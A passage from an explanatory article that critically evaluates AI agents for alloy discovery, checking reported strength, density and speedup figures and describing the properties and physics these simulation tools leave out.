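| 14.5 Al, 27.0 Co, 21.5 Cr, 13.0 Fe, 24.0 Ni | 784 | 378 | 25.2 |
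| 14.5 Al, 27.0 Co, 21.0 Cr, 13.5 Fe, 24.0 Ni | 783 | 397 | 26.0 |

### How good are the new alloys?

The final titanium alloy has a density of 4.32 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 4.70 for Ti-185. Yang and colleagues report that it is 8.1% less dense and 13.0% stronger than this aerospace benchmark. The measurements support this for metal straight from the mould, which is a fair way to compare two compositions but isn't how engineers normally use Ti-185. The handbook table that GPT-4o extracted lists a yield strength of 1,380 megapascals for Ti-185, presumably after heat treatment. Dividing by density gives a specific strength of about 297, compared with 218 for the new alloy. Heat treatment might also strengthen the new alloy, but it has not yet been compared with Ti-185 at its best.

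The published specific strength of the new alloy is 243, not 218. The paper presents the 243 figure alongside the yield strength, but it matches the ultimate strength (the highest stress before the alloy breaks) divided by the density. The new alloy stretches only half as far as Ti-185. It is about 10% aluminium by weight. Most titanium alloys contain less, because that much aluminium encourages a brittle ordered phase, which Yang and colleagues found in the metal. They consider the loss of ductility acceptable in an alloy designed for low weight, but it might not be acceptable for many aircraft parts.

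The simulation helped more in lowering the density than in raising the strength. The predicted yield strengths of the three titanium alloys are almost identical, and lower density alone raises the score by 41%, out of a reported total rise of 42%. The measured strength, however, rose by 112 megapascals. One likely reason is the very fine particles that the team saw under the electron microscope. The formula leaves out strengthening by such particles.

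Before correction, the formula predicted that strength would fall along this path, from 1,024 to 927 megapascals. AutoMAT adjusts its predictions with a small statistical model based on nine handbook alloys, and the adjusted values rise by 2 megapascals. Yang and colleagues count this as the correct ranking. But the errors for the same alloys are 61 to 171 megapascals, much larger than the 2-megapascal rise, so three samples in the right order are weak evidence that the correction works.

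For the high-entropy alloy, the predictions were about twice the measured values. The paper reports a 28.2% improvement in yield strength, which matches neither new composition. The alloy AutoMAT ranked first is 24% stronger than the starting alloy, and a composition from the previous round is 30% stronger. Both new alloys are still highly ductile by ordinary standards, but they stretch less than half as far as the original. Metallurgists already knew that adding aluminium hardens this family of alloys by turning part of the FCC structure into BCC, so the direction of the search was unsurprising.

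Yang and colleagues write that AutoMAT shortens alloy discovery from years to weeks. For the high-entropy alloy, they compare two weeks of automated calculation with about eight years of manual work, a 233-fold speedup. They assume that a specialist would evaluate all 200,000 possible compositions at 100 a day. AutoMAT evaluated fewer than 6,000, which would take a specialist about 12 weeks at the same rate. On that basis, the speedup is about sevenfold, which is still worthwhile and frees the specialist for other work.

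Despite these problems, AutoMAT provides a measured test of alloys that the system itself chose, which OptiMat Alloys so far lacks. The test revealed errors that no comparison between simulations would have found.

### Properties outside the agent's reach

OptiMat Alloys does not calculate yield strength, fracture, corrosion, grain structure or the effects of processing, though these often determine whether an alloy is useful.

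Yield strength depends on how easily dislocations can move through the metal. Grain boundaries block them, so smaller grains make a metal stronger. The usual formula is

σ<sub>y</sub> = σ<sub>0</sub> + *k*/√*d*

where *d* is the grain size and σ<sub>0</sub> the strength without grain boundaries. For the alloy of chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt and nickel, *k* is about 500 megapascals times the square root of a micrometre. Grains of 100 micrometres then add 50 megapascals, and grains of 1 micrometre add 500. Rolling and heating can therefore multiply the strength of a sheet several times over without changing its composition and with little effect on its stiffness.

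Yang and colleagues compared their strength formula with published measurements, and the results show how much such details matter. For the same five-metal alloy, the formula gives 136 megapascals with grains of 100 micrometres, while the published value is 410 megapascals. Grains of a few micrometres in the measured sample could explain the difference. The formula also gives half the measured strength for a mixture of titanium, zirconium, hafnium and niobium, and nearly twice the measured strength for CoCrFeNi with a little aluminium.

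OptiMat Alloys could take a first step in this direction. In a common theory of how mixed atoms hinder dislocations, the strength of a random alloy grows with its shear modulus and with the size differences between its atoms. The shear modulus is available from the stored stiffness, and a few extra relaxations could provide the size differences. This would estimate σ<sub>0</sub> for FCC alloys, but not the contribution of grains or fine particles.

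Fracture is harder to predict because cracks usually start at pores, impurities or weak grain boundaries, none of which exist in a perfect repeating block. The Pugh ratio is only a rough substitute for predicting it. Corrosion depends on the surface and its surroundings. Stainless steel resists rust because chromium forms a thin oxide film. Simulating that requires oxygen, water and a surface, whereas OptiMat Alloys models the inside of a dry metal. Processing affects all these properties. The same melt can become a porous film, a coarse casting or a rolled sheet, and the agent would return the same values for all three.

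Even a property that the agent calculates can depend on physics that it omits. One of the earlier successes of machine learning with high-entropy alloys is an example. *Discovering new materials with the help of machine learning* (2022), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Iron Research (MPIE) in Düsseldorf, announced a method for finding compositions with targeted properties. An international team had applied it to Invar alloys, which hardly expand when heated. *High Entropy Alloy SDiscovery with Machine Learning* describes a loop of machine learning, DFT, thermodynamic calculations and targeted experiments that identified two such alloys of iron, nickel, cobalt and chromium.

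These are the four metals in Hu and Turlo's test alloy, and thermal expansion is on OptiMat's list of properties. But Invar alloys barely expand because heat weakens their magnetism, which shrinks the crystal and offsets the normal expansion. OptiMat Alloys leaves out this effect, so it would probably predict ordinary expansion for both alloys, and a user who relied on it would miss them.

### A starting point for experts

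These limits fit Turlo's caution, reported by GGBA, that the results are starting points for experts. For a proposed structural alloy, an expert would want to calculate the thermodynamics of the competing phases, then cast a small sample, take an X-ray pattern and test its hardness.

Users can easily forget this caution when the output looks finished, as it did in the answer with the mistake about ductility. A short statement next to each result would help a newcomer more than a general warning in a press release. It would list the interatomic potential used, the known errors for similar alloys and the properties not covered.

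Turlo and Hu don't expect the agent to replace computational specialists. "Our agents handle routine calculations," they say in the announcement on AZoM. The planned agents for ceramics, metal oxides and amorphous materials could reuse much of the interface and database, but they would need new tools for the physics.

Ceramics and oxides have separate sites for metal atoms and for oxygen or other non-metals, so the five simple crystal types are not enough. The Hubbard corrections in the training data may also make the potentials less consistent for these materials. An amorphous material has no lattice to fill, so the usual method is to melt a block in the simulation and cool it quickly. Cooling 500 atoms from 3,000 to 300 kelvin at a trillion kelvin per second takes 2.7 million steps of one femtosecond. At a tenth of a second per step, one block takes about three days to compute, compared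 with a few minutes for a crystal.

An amorphous agent would fill an obvious gap, though, since most of the compositions on the six-metal wafer were amorphous.

### Laboratories that make and test alloys automatically

If simulations can't predict how an alloy will perform, researchers can try to make the experiments faster. Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M to create AI-powered foundry for faster alloy discovery* (2026) announced a $2 million grant in October for the Aggie AI Foundry, a laboratory where AI would suggest alloys and robotic arms would mix, melt and test them. The university expects to cut the time from idea to tested alloy from months to a week or less.

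The foundry does not exist yet, so this is still a goal. According to the university, existing automated laboratories concentrate on materials that are easy to make, while new alloys can require temperatures of up to 3,000 °C. Raymundo Arróyave, one of the two professors behind the project, says that computational tools can predict some of an alloy's behaviour, but that none can predict how it will behave overall. He compares his students to cooks who want to be chefs but spend their time chopping onions. Hu and Turlo make a similar argument about routine calculations.

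OptiMat Alloys could help such a laboratory choose what to melt. One graphics card can calculate the full set of properties for about 50 compositions in a week, about as many as a foundry could make in a year at one alloy a week. The agent could rule out candidates that are too dense, not stiff enough or very unlikely to mix. It couldn't rank the rest by strength or corrosion resistance, so the foundry would still have to test a varied selection instead of only the top of a list.

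Measurements of stiffness, density and crystal structure for a few dozen alloys, all made in the same way, would also allow a much better check of the agent's potentials than one four-metal alloy and two spots on a film. At present the database is designed for calculations. Hu and Turlo list no fields for measured values or for how a sample was cast, heated or rolled. Someone would have to add these before a user could compare a prediction with the real alloy.
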